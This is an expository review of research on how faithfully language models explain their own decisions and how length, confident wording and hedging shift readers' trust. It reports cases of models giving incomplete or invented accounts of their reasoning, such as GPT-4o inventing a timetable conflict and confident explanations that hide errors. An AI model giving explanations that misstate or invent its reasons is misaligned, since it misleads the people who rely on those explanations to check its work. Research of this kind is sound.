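The choice of factors improved with each increase in reasoning, while their order improved with a little reasoning and then levelled off. It is unclear whether the model got better at explaining its decisions or made decisions that were easier to explain. Reasoning can change which adviser a model picks and why, and a choice that depends on fewer facts is easier to explain with a list of three.

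In the adviser task, Opus 4.6 left out a stronger factor less often than Sonnet 5 did, whether strength was measured by necessity (51 against 64 per cent) or by sufficiency (52 against 76 per cent). Sonnet, however, ordered the factors it listed better. Opus would be the better choice for an operator who checks all three listed factors.

Pawar and colleagues tried four prompts that had the model do more work on the explanation itself, such as imagining altered inputs or criticising and revising its list. None consistently brought the order of the factors closer to their ranking by necessity score.

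### The risk that models named most often

In the adviser task, the facts models named most often were also the ones that mattered most on average. Across the 18 facts, how often models named a fact had a correlation of 0.903 with its necessity score and 0.808 with its sufficiency score. Across the eight message risks, the correlations were only 0.690 for necessity and 0.500 for sufficiency.

When a message contained a jailbreak attempt, models named it more often than they named any other risk that was present. But harmful requests had the highest average necessity and sufficiency, followed by requests for illegal advice. A supervisor who tallied a month of explanations would probably conclude that jailbreak attempts were driving the risk scores and might spend time on the wrong filter. Pawar and colleagues suggest that models may name the category that seems most critical or best sums up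 the message.

The models may have been right, though. A jailbreak attempt is most dangerous when it accompanies a harmful request. If the researchers delete the jailbreak attempt and leave the harmful request, the message may still score 5. If they keep the jailbreak attempt but pair it with an ordinary request, it has nothing harmful to unlock. A factor that matters mainly in combination with others can therefore score low on both necessity and sufficiency. The pump's two faults would each score 0 on necessity.

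### What the scores depend on

Whether a factor counts as necessary also depends on how far the researchers move it. On a ten-point scale, their rule turns a 10 into a 1 but a 5 into a 6, so a factor in the middle of its scale hardly changes and may look unimportant. Any change in the risk score counts equally, whether from 5 to 4 or from 5 to 1.

The wording of a passage also affects the risk score. In a check with Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the researchers replaced a risky passage with another from the same category, and the score still changed about 30 per cent of the time. In the main experiment, deleting the third named risk changed the score only 22.4 per cent of the time on average. The two figures come from different sets of models, but small differences in necessity between risks may be due as much to phrasing as to the risks themselves.

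The fixed list of names makes the explanations testable, but it also limits what the operator can learn from them. All the names in the adviser task refer to the client, so an explanation couldn't show that a model favoured whichever adviser came first. Nor could it show that two facts mattered only together. Letting models use their own words caused a different problem. When the researchers repeated a question, the text changed in 92.9 per cent of the positions in the adviser task, partly because the models paraphrased themselves.

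The clients' details also fit together less well than those of real clients, whose income, assets and age tend to be correlated. The researchers drew each fact from a predefined pool and then changed one at a time. They reviewed 30 samples across the two tasks for realistic combinations. Other researchers can't rerun the tests on the same records, because BNY's evaluation formats are proprietary and some of the messages could be harmful.

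### The smallest change that would alter the decision

A list of factors doesn't tell a client what would have led to a different recommendation. A counterfactual explanation can do this very briefly. For example, a model might predict that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and explain that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110.

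Such an explanation is false if the model would still predict high risk at 110, and true but exaggerated if the model would already predict low risk at 130. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested for both faults with three small datasets on income, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset contains every combination of values for two to four features, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers collected the model's prediction for every case, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each prediction.

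They measured the size of a change by dividing the difference in each feature by that feature's range and averaging over the features. Suppose a model predicts that an 8,000-square-foot house is worth more than $1.5 million, but would switch to "below" if the area were 6,000. Areas in the dataset range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, and there are four features, so the smallest change that switches the prediction has a size of (2,000/9,500)/4, or 0.053. If the model proposes 7,500 square feet, its explanation is invalid because the prediction stays the same. If it proposes 2,000, its explanation is valid, but the change has a size of 0.158, which exceeds the smallest sufficient change by 0.105.

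The models proposed changes under two prompts. One simply asked for a change that would alter the prediction, while the other asked for the smallest such change and explained how to measure it. These are the results for two of the seven models:

| Dataset | Model | Valid, any change | Excess, any change | Valid, smallest change | Excess, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.14 | 15.2% | 0.03 |
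| Income | o3 | 100% | 0.16 | 49.6% | 0.02 |
| House prices | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10.3% | 0.01 |
| House prices | o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40.3% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.30 | 25.3% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 31.8% | 0.02 |

When the models could choose any change, they tended to propose extreme ones. Asked to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest one in the dataset 46 per cent of the time, with the maximum area and the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an answer is valid but reveals almost nothing about the model's decision threshold. When the models had to keep their changes small, most of the changes were too small to alter the decision. The figures for how far changes exceeded the minimum look good in that condition only because they leave out invalid proposals. No model found the exact smallest change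 more than 32 per cent of the time on any dataset.

Difficulty with the arithmetic can't fully explain these failures, since o3 always picked the nearest of four candidate houses in a separate test. Unstable predictions don't seem to be the main cause either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91.4 per cent of Llama's invalid proposals stayed invalid under every wording. They also read 30 reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 70B and found that the model considered what makes houses expensive but didn't try to predict its own answer. Explicit instructions to make that prediction raised the share of valid changes only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

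### Why a later study found better results

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or decided whether one sentence follows from another, and then made minimal edits to the text to reverse their own answers. The table shows how often the edits succeeded with the basic prompt:

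| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3B | 43.7% | 20.7% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in model size adds about 12 percentage points. The 2025 study found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance, but its smallest model had 27 billion parameters. In the newer results, most of the improvement comes below that size. On film reviews, for example, Llama improved by only 2.5 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

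Llama 70B succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in 2026, but at most about 25 per cent of the time in 2025, when it had to find the smallest change. Size can't explain the gap, and although the versions differ slightly (3.1 and 3.3), the tasks differ far more. Anyone who knows English can turn a negative review into a positive one by replacing "dull" with "engaging", so the model needs no special knowledge of itself to do it. To find the smallest change that lowers its estimate for a house, the model has to know its own threshold, and it can't work out from general knowledge about houses whether that threshold is 7,500 or 6,000 square feet.

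The two studies also measure smallness differently. Kalyvas and colleagues compare the edited text with the original, and say they don't claim to have found the smallest possible edits. In the example illustrating their prompts, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit reverses the answer, but a reader can't tell whether changing one of the three criticisms would have been enough. This is compatible with the 2025 result that models can easily produce valid changes when the changes don't have to be the smallest.

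A trade-off also appears within the 2026 results. In one condition, the model first listed the words that had caused its answer and could then change only those. This produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 settings, and the edits that best matched the evidence marked by human annotators, also in 15 of 20. But for several of the stronger models, the edits changed the answer less often. The success rate for Qwen 72B on film reviews fell from 94.0 to 82.9 per cent. The edits looked more sensible to people but were less reliable as accounts of the model's behaviour. In these cases, the listed words may have left out something else that supported the answer.

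*iFlip* (2026) has the model revise its first edit repeatedly, using feedback that includes the confidence of the prediction and the words that influenced it most. This balanced the validity and small size of the edits better than three existing methods did. Repeated revision takes more computation, but the resulting explanation is based on tested behaviour instead of the model's description of itself.

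An explanation that gives a valid and truly minimal change can still leave out most of the causes. For the pump, the smallest change that alters the advice is losing the standby, and an explanation that mentions only this leaves out both faults.

### What completeness costs when the reasons are known

Completeness is easier to measure when a conventional program makes the decision and a language model only explains it. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) used a program that plans university degrees and, in another task, schedules projects. A student might ask why the plan doesn't put Programming Fundamentals in semester 4. The program adds that placement as a rule, requires a plan at least as good as the original, and looks for a minimal set of rules that cannot all hold together. Removing any one of these rules would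 resolve the conflict within the set. They are the reasons a complete explanation should mention.

GPT-4o then wrote a brief explanation from one of two prompts. Both listed the same reasons, but one also showed which reasons were connected because they concerned the same part of the plan. The researchers call this a graph of reasons. They compared 65 pairs of explanations for each task:

| Task | Prompt | Reasons mentioned | Words |
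|---|---|---|---|
| Degree planning | list of reasons | 64% | 62 |
| Degree planning | graph of reasons | 84% | 82 |
| Project scheduling | list of reasons | 69% | 85 |
| Project scheduling | graph of reasons | 85% | 107 |

With about 20 more words, completeness rose by 20 percentage points in degree planning and 16 in scheduling. The longer explanations were no harder to read for degrees and slightly easier for projects, according to a standard readability formula. The model could give complete explanations without the graph when there were fewer than five reasons. The graph helped most when there were between five and ten.

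However, completeness rose almost exactly in proportion to length. Lera-Leri and colleagues didn't test whether the model would have done as well with the plain list if they had asked for 20 more words. Their worked example, a question about Programming Fundamentals, suggests that the graph can do more than add length. Both explanations are about 95 words long, but the one based on the graph mentions all eight reasons and the other mentions three. The less complete one says that "university rules may restrict when certain subjects can be taken" instead of naming three timetable restrictions.

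The complete explanation still doesn't spell out why semester 4 is too late. That can be done in 46 words: "Both follow-on subjects run only in spring, so taking Programming Fundamentals in semester 4 would push them to semester 6. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, needs one of them first and runs only in autumn, so it would fall in semester 7 of a six-semester degree." This version omits only the rule that a student can't take a subject twice. It is half as long and easy to check because it follows the conflict from one semester to the next.

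A student who hears every reason in the set may still not have heard every obstacle, because several minimal sets of rules may rule out the same request and the program reports only one. If the university waived one of the eight rules for this student, another set could still block the plan.

The program's check is still valuable because the language model can invent a conflict. With the program's analysis, the student learns that moving Programming Fundamentals to semester 3 would have given an equally good plan. When the researchers asked GPT-4o why the course wasn't in semester 3, without giving it the analysis, it answered that the move would violate the prerequisite timing of other subjects.

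## How length and hedging change readers' confidence

GPT-4o's invented timetable conflict could easily have convinced a student who had no way to check it. Such readers have to judge an answer partly by its presentation, including its length and how sure it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested the effects of both on 301 people. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study (UC Irvine, 2025). The models tested are now old, so the results are mainly evidence about readers.

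### Nine versions of an explanation

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history. GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. Each participant read 40 questions with one model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 people read explanations in which the model had to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer and give a long reason, a short reason or none. Combining the three levels of certainty with the three lengths produced nine versions.

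The median long explanation had 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o, and the median short one had 34, 24 and 24, in the same order. The versions that gave no reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine words. Each question appeared about equally often in every version, regardless of the model's actual confidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

Steyvers and colleagues compared the readers' estimates with the model's confidence, which readers never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

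They measured calibration by sorting the estimates into bands of equal width. For each band, they took the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent confident in each of ten answers, of which six are right, and 50 per cent confident in each of ten others, of which five are right. The differences are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15.

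Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If a reader gives 90, 80 and 60 per cent to three right answers, and 70 and 50 per cent to two wrong ones, the right answer has the higher estimate in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 0.83.

A reader can be good at calibration and bad at discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time. A reader who is 60 per cent confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to reject. A reader who is 99 per cent confident in every right answer and 98 per cent confident in every wrong one discriminates perfectly but trusts the model far too much.

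These are the results for the models and their readers. The bottom row comes from a simulation based on the second experiment.

| Whose confidence | Calibration error: GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o | Discrimination: GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
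| Readers, hedge matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the differences between the first two rows the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. With default explanations, readers were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the model's confidence separated them fairly well. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at telling them apart.

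Readers may have looked more overconfident than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o answered 85 per cent of the initial 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63 per cent of the final set, so someone with an accurate general impression of the model would have overrated it in the experiment. The choice of questions doesn't explain readers' poor discrimination between right and wrong answers, which depends only on how they rank the answers.

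Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why the explanations conveyed so little of the models' confidence. Training on human preferences may favour detailed, convincing text, or the most probable continuation may be text that supports the answer a model has already committed to.

### More words, more confidence

In the second experiment, readers were more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after none. The evidence was stronger for the second difference, with a Bayes factor of over 100, compared with 25 for the first. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference.

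The extra text did not help readers spot wrong answers. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with ones that gave no reasons, and the data favored no difference over a difference by a factor of about four. Both scores are below the 0.59 to 0.60 for default explanations, probably because the hedges were unrelated to the model's confidence. A reader who took "I am not sure" seriously would have lowered their trust in right answers as readily as in wrong ones.

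The long explanations also contained more arguments than the short ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of word count. It does show that readers couldn't use the extra content to judge the answer.

### Matching the hedge to the model's confidence

A hedge should be more useful if "not sure" appears only when the model's confidence is low. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues reused the second experiment's data and discarded every rating for which the hedge did not match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept the "not sure" ratings if confidence was at most 0.65, the "somewhat sure" ratings if it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and the "sure" ratings if it was above 0.75.

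Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the bottom row of the table shows. For GPT-4o, the readers' calibration error fell below the model's own. But nobody in the experiment used a system whose hedges matched its confidence. People who worked with one for weeks might learn to rely on the hedges, or might stop noticing them.

The researchers also chose the two cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. The improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.649 and calibration error 0.203, both still better than with default explanations. However, the gains were only just over half as large as with the best cut-offs.

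Judging the model's answers better did not help readers answer more accurately themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, and they picked the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Their accuracy did not improve when the hedge matched the model's confidence. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can check it, but most participants did not know enough to find a better one.

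### When a hedge brings different reasons

To get hedged text, the researchers asked each model to explain "why you are not sure" of its answer, which is a request for reasons to doubt it. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 gave such reasons. The example question describes a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the model has to say what the carts now have in common. The right answer is A, velocity.

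| Version | Reason given | Answer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sure, long | The carts stick together, so they share a final velocity | A |
| Not sure, long | Velocity includes direction, and the carts might move in different directions; but they stuck together, so they probably don't | A |
| Not sure, short | The carts may have different velocities before and after the collision | D, linear momentum |

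A reader of the short version might lose confidence in A because the text includes the words "not sure", gets the physics wrong, or ends by endorsing D. The effect of length is also hard to separate from that of content, because the longer hedged explanation returns to the right answer, which is a good reason to trust A more.

The reason-free versions avoid this problem because they differ only in the hedge, but the paper's tests of hedging seem to combine all three lengths. A third experiment, with another 81 people, is more informative. In it, Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to rewrite their own default explanations in a less or more certain tone. In the carts example, all three rewrites keep the original reasons almost word for word. After the same matching procedure, discrimination was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2, about as good as in the second experiment.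 So tone alone probably accounts for much of the benefit, provided the rewrites also kept the reasons intact for the other questions.

### Confident wording and missed errors

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) looked at whether a confident tone stops people from noticing faulty reasoning. In the revised version of the study, 800 people each saw one picture of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's verdict. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three faults: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

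The researchers varied the tone by swapping words. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones "definitely" and "without doubt". The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average, so this study separates tone from length much better than the carts example.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
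|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Participants reported fewer errors when the wording was confident, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. The difference between hedged and neutral wording is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, so the study is better evidence that confident wording discourages scrutiny than that hedging encourages it.

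Some of the drop in reported errors may be an improvement, because confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. Participants reported errors in about 58 per cent of the faulty explanations, but the three figures in the table average only 46 per cent, so they must also cover explanations without faults. Participants wrongly reported errors in 15.5 per cent of those. However, Park and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect on explanations with a missing step, so fewer false alarms are unlikely to account for the whole drop.

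Missing steps were also the hardest fault to notice. Participants reported an error in 39.4 per cent of explanations with a missing step, compared with 69.0 per cent of those with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail. In 27.5 per cent of the cases with a missing step, the participant didn't notice the fault and rated the verdict or the system at least 5 out of 7, about twice the rate for the other faults. A missing step in an argument isn't quite the same as a missing cause of a decision, and some participants may have thought the step too obvious to state. But an explanation that omits causes, such as "vibration is high", is also harder to fault than a contradictory one because it contains no visible error.

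Participants also seem to have judged the reasoning by its conclusion. When the reasoning was sound, they reported an error 4 per cent of the time if the verdict matched the one in the dataset and 27 per cent of the time if it didn't.

### Length in newer studies

Newer studies give less support to the idea that longer explanations are more convincing. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire, first alone and then again after seeing advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw the advice without reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and the third saw three.

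In the first 20 rounds, participants and the model had the same ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, and the researchers told them the model did not have it.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information | Agreement, participant knows more | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
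| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Chen and colleagues found that showing the reasoning raised agreement, but tripling the lines of argument made no reliable difference. This partly agrees with the older study by Steyvers and colleagues, which also found stronger evidence for an effect of adding a short reason than for an effect of lengthening it. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence on a fine scale, whereas Chen and colleagues recorded a yes-or-no choice, which may not change when confidence shifts slightly.

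The last column matters most to someone who knows something the model doesn't, like the operator who has heard that electricians are working on the emergency supply. Participants knew exactly what the model was missing, but even brief reasoning led them to use their own knowledge less, so a designer can't solve that problem by shortening the text.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared a full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, and two kinds of explanation written after the answer. High-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Most of them could not solve the problems themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

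| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted more answers of both kinds with the full trace than with the summary, which is consistent with a length effect. But each group had only 25 people, so each percentage comes from about 100 judgements and could easily be off by five points or more.

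In Palod and colleagues' study, the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers were 20.8 points apart when people saw arguments for and against the answer, and 21.0 points apart when they saw the full trace. These figures don't quite support the study's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People did accept the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided arguments, which matters more where a wrong answer is dangerous. Like the hedged explanations of the carts, these arguments give readers reasons to doubt the answer, but they do so whether or not the model is unsure.

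Readers were poor judges of which text came from the model's own reasoning. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, yet in 83.0 per cent of cases readers said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the traces.

### Hedging in newer studies

Recent work mostly confirms that stated certainty affects readers, though the location and language of the uncertainty also matter. In an experiment by Sun with about 200 people, participants' confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low (p < 0.001). Confidence did not differ significantly between participants who read an explanation of the uncertainty, an explanation of the verdict or no explanation (p = 0.652). These results support the claim that hedging affects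 confidence, but not the claim that any added text raises it.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares uncertainty shown for single tokens, for the relations stated in a text and for the output as a whole. Marking single tokens made people agree with the AI more often. The other two formats lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, but only marking relations led them to click fewer links and make fewer web searches. People who saw marked relations did not agree with the AI more often, but they seem to have relied on the marked uncertainty instead of checking elsewhere.

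*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested how hedges affect bilingual speakers' reliance on a model's answers. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied least on hedged answers, more on confident ones, and most on plain answers with no expression of certainty, so a model that omits its doubts can lead readers to rely on its answer more.

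The same hedge affected readers differently in different languages. Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. When prompted to express its certainty, GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59 per cent of its Japanese answers but only about 4 per cent of its English ones. Readers' greater reliance on hedged Japanese answers cancelled out the protection from wrong answers that the extra hedging might have given them. A developer who has tested hedges only on English speakers would need to test them again in Japanese.

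## Whether hedging removes causes from an explanation

Hedging can change the content of an explanation as well as readers' trust in it. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5's short explanation of its doubts about the colliding carts ended with a different answer. A hedged explanation might also lose causes without replacing them, depending largely on what the hedge applies to.

### What a hedge can apply to

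Besides the decision or one of its causes, a hedge can apply to any claim to know the causes. Each of these explanations of the advice to stop the pump contains one of the three kinds:

| Explanation | What the hedge applies to | Causes named, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| "The pump should probably stop, because vibration and bearing temperature are over limit and a standby is available." | the decision | 3 |
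| "Vibration exceeds the limit; the temperature reading does too, but that sensor is unreliable." | one cause | 2 |
| "Several factors may have contributed." | whether the causes can be named | 0 |

The explanation that mentions the unreliable sensor omits the standby, but the hedge doesn't cause the omission, because one could mention the standby without changing the hedge. The hedge also helps the operator, who can test the sensor before taking the bearing apart.

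"Several factors may have contributed" omits the causes because it uses "several factors" in place of their names. The word "may" only makes this vagueness sound like caution, and "Several factors contributed" is just as empty.

A hedge on a cause can also be ambiguous. "A hot bearing may have contributed" could express doubt about whether the bearing is hot or about whether the temperature reading influenced the advice. The model's rule uses the reading, so a faulty sensor that shows a high temperature affects the advice exactly as a working one would. A causally complete explanation therefore has to mention the reading even if nobody trusts it.

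If the evidence doesn't support any cause, it is better to say that the causes are unknown than to name one.

### Explaining an unusual day

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether stricter instructions, including one to hedge, keep language models from naming unsupported causes. The models explained why a college student had been less active, slept less or felt worse than usual on a particular day. The study checks whether the data in the prompt support the causes the models name. It can't measure faithfulness, because the models were explaining a person's day rather than their own decisions.

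The data came from three earlier studies of US students, called StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, which combined automatic sensing with the students' own reports of their mood. Zhu and colleagues selected 829 cases in which activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below the student's recent average. If the values were normally distributed, about 16 per cent of all days would meet this threshold, so many of the selected cases may have had no special cause to find.

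The models explained each case at three levels of evidence, always covering the day in question and the days just before it:

- activity, sleep and, where available, mood
- the same data plus signs of interaction, such as conversations, calls and phone use
- all of that plus context, such as location and the academic calendar, or in StudentLife the student's own classes and deadlines

There were also two prompts. The open prompt was a question about what may have contributed to the unusual day. The bounded prompt added six rules. The model had to use only the listed evidence, propose only causes it could trace to the data, acknowledge missing values, use hedges such as "may suggest" when the evidence was weak, separate observations from interpretations, and respect the order of events. Three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano, answered every combination, producing 14,922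 explanations.

Only one of the six rules is about hedging, so the study can't show what hedging does by itself. The open prompt also encouraged caution by telling the models to be honest about uncertainty and to flag weak evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. Three were about unsupported causes, three about missing data, three about overconfidence, four about timing and three about unsupported diagnoses, such as inferring anxiety from a lack of sleep. The overreach score is the share of questions with the answer "yes". An explanation with five faults, for example, scores 5/16, or 0.31. The table shows the average scores, with the open prompt before the arrow and the bounded prompt after it:

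| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

The bounded prompt lowered the average score by 37 to 42 per cent, or about one fault per explanation. The reduction was about 60 per cent for GPT-5 nano but only 6 to 18 per cent for Qwen.

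Unsupported causes were the most common kind of overreach. With the open prompt, the judge answered "yes" to 39 per cent of the questions about them in StudentLife, 30 per cent in GLOBEM and 33 per cent in CollegeExperience. The models usually described the day correctly and then blamed stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough evidence. Zhu and colleagues report that the bounded prompt reduced causal and diagnostic overreach most consistently, while overconfidence fell less evenly. The prompt seems to have been better at removing causes than at softening the wording. But removing causes was intended, since one of the prompt's rules told the models to leave out any they couldn't trace to the data.

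Some of the improvement may come from the scoring, which counts failing to hedge and presenting speculation as established as separate faults. A model that only adds "may" in the right places can avoid both and lower its score by 0.125, more than the average reduction. Zhu and colleagues warn that such wording doesn't supply the missing evidence. "May suggest stress" is still an overreach if the data contain no evidence of stress.

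More evidence didn't reliably lower the score. In GLOBEM, with the open prompt, Llama's score fell from 0.123 with the least evidence to 0.016 with the most, but GPT-5 nano's rose from 0.193 to 0.215. An explanation that lists the readings without explaining anything can score 0, so a low score isn't necessarily good. Llama, the smallest of the three models, may sometimes have done little more than repeat a long list.

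### Whether useful causes disappeared too

Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much useful content the bounded prompt removed. The data don't show why a student had an inactive day, so nobody can count the true causes an explanation lost.

One example shows how a useful cause might disappear. A student was hardly active on a day with 11.65 hours of sleep, well above their average. Given the bounded prompt, GPT-5 nano reported both facts without naming a cause and scored a perfect 0. Sleeping for almost 12 hours leaves less time to be active, and the student might have found that connection helpful. But the judge's instructions ruled out common-sense assumptions, so the model might have scored worse for making it.

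In a similar case, a student had slept for 13.86 hours. Llama wrote that it couldn't conclusively determine the reason for the low activity, but still suggested interpretations. The judge found five faults. A model can say that the causes are unknown and still name some.

In another case, the record listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a day that it also flagged for too little sleep. With the open prompt, GPT-5 nano called the value unusual for that student and then suggested possible causes. A day has only 24 hours, so the most useful explanation would have cast doubt on the reading, like the pump explanation that mentions the unreliable sensor. None of the 16 questions checks whether an explanation does this.

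The scores for individual explanations are also uncertain. When two of the researchers graded 100 explanations, they agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether there was any overreach. Their scores differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the bounded prompt's average effect. Random disagreements should mostly cancel out over thousands of explanations, but a bias in the judge would not. The agreement figures compare the two researchers with each other, so they don't show how well Claude's verdicts matched theirs.

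### Advice without doubts about cause

The models in the sensor study named causes too readily even when prompted to be careful. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) examines whether this depends on what the user wants. It uses six business scenarios about companies adopting AI. Each has an academic version, in which the user describes a statistical relationship and asks whether it is causal, and a practical version, in which the user asks for advice. Four models each answered every version ten times, giving 480 answers.

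Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers from 0 to 3:

| Grade | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 0 | treats the correlation as causal |
| 1 | adds only a vague reservation, such as "for reference only" |
| 2 | names a specific alternative, such as another factor that could explain the result |
| 3 | also explains what evidence is missing, such as a control group |

Okumura counts an answer as cautious if it scores at least 2. This rule separates hedges that add causal content from those that don't. In one scenario, a consulting firm's report-writing time fell by 40 per cent after it introduced AI, but the firm may have improved its workflow at the same time. "Please consider this carefully" would score 1. "Changes to the workflow may explain part of the saving" would score 2, because it makes the explanation more complete by naming another possible cause.

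These are the shares of cautious answers:

| Model | Academic version | Practical version | After a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The last column comes from a second experiment. The models answered the practical questions again, then received one more message: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Their answers before this message were about as incautious as in the first experiment (6.7 to 18.3 per cent).

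The drop in the practical version is very large, but the comparison has a serious flaw. Okumura writes that both versions contain the same statistical content, but the full prompts show that five of the six practical versions contain no statistics. In one of them, a supervisor has ordered the department to adopt AI, and the user asks how to draw up a plan. These five prompts give the model no correlation to question. Okumura explains in an appendix that the figures were left out intentionally, because repeating them would have changed the information in the prompt as well as its framing, but leaving them out also changes the information.

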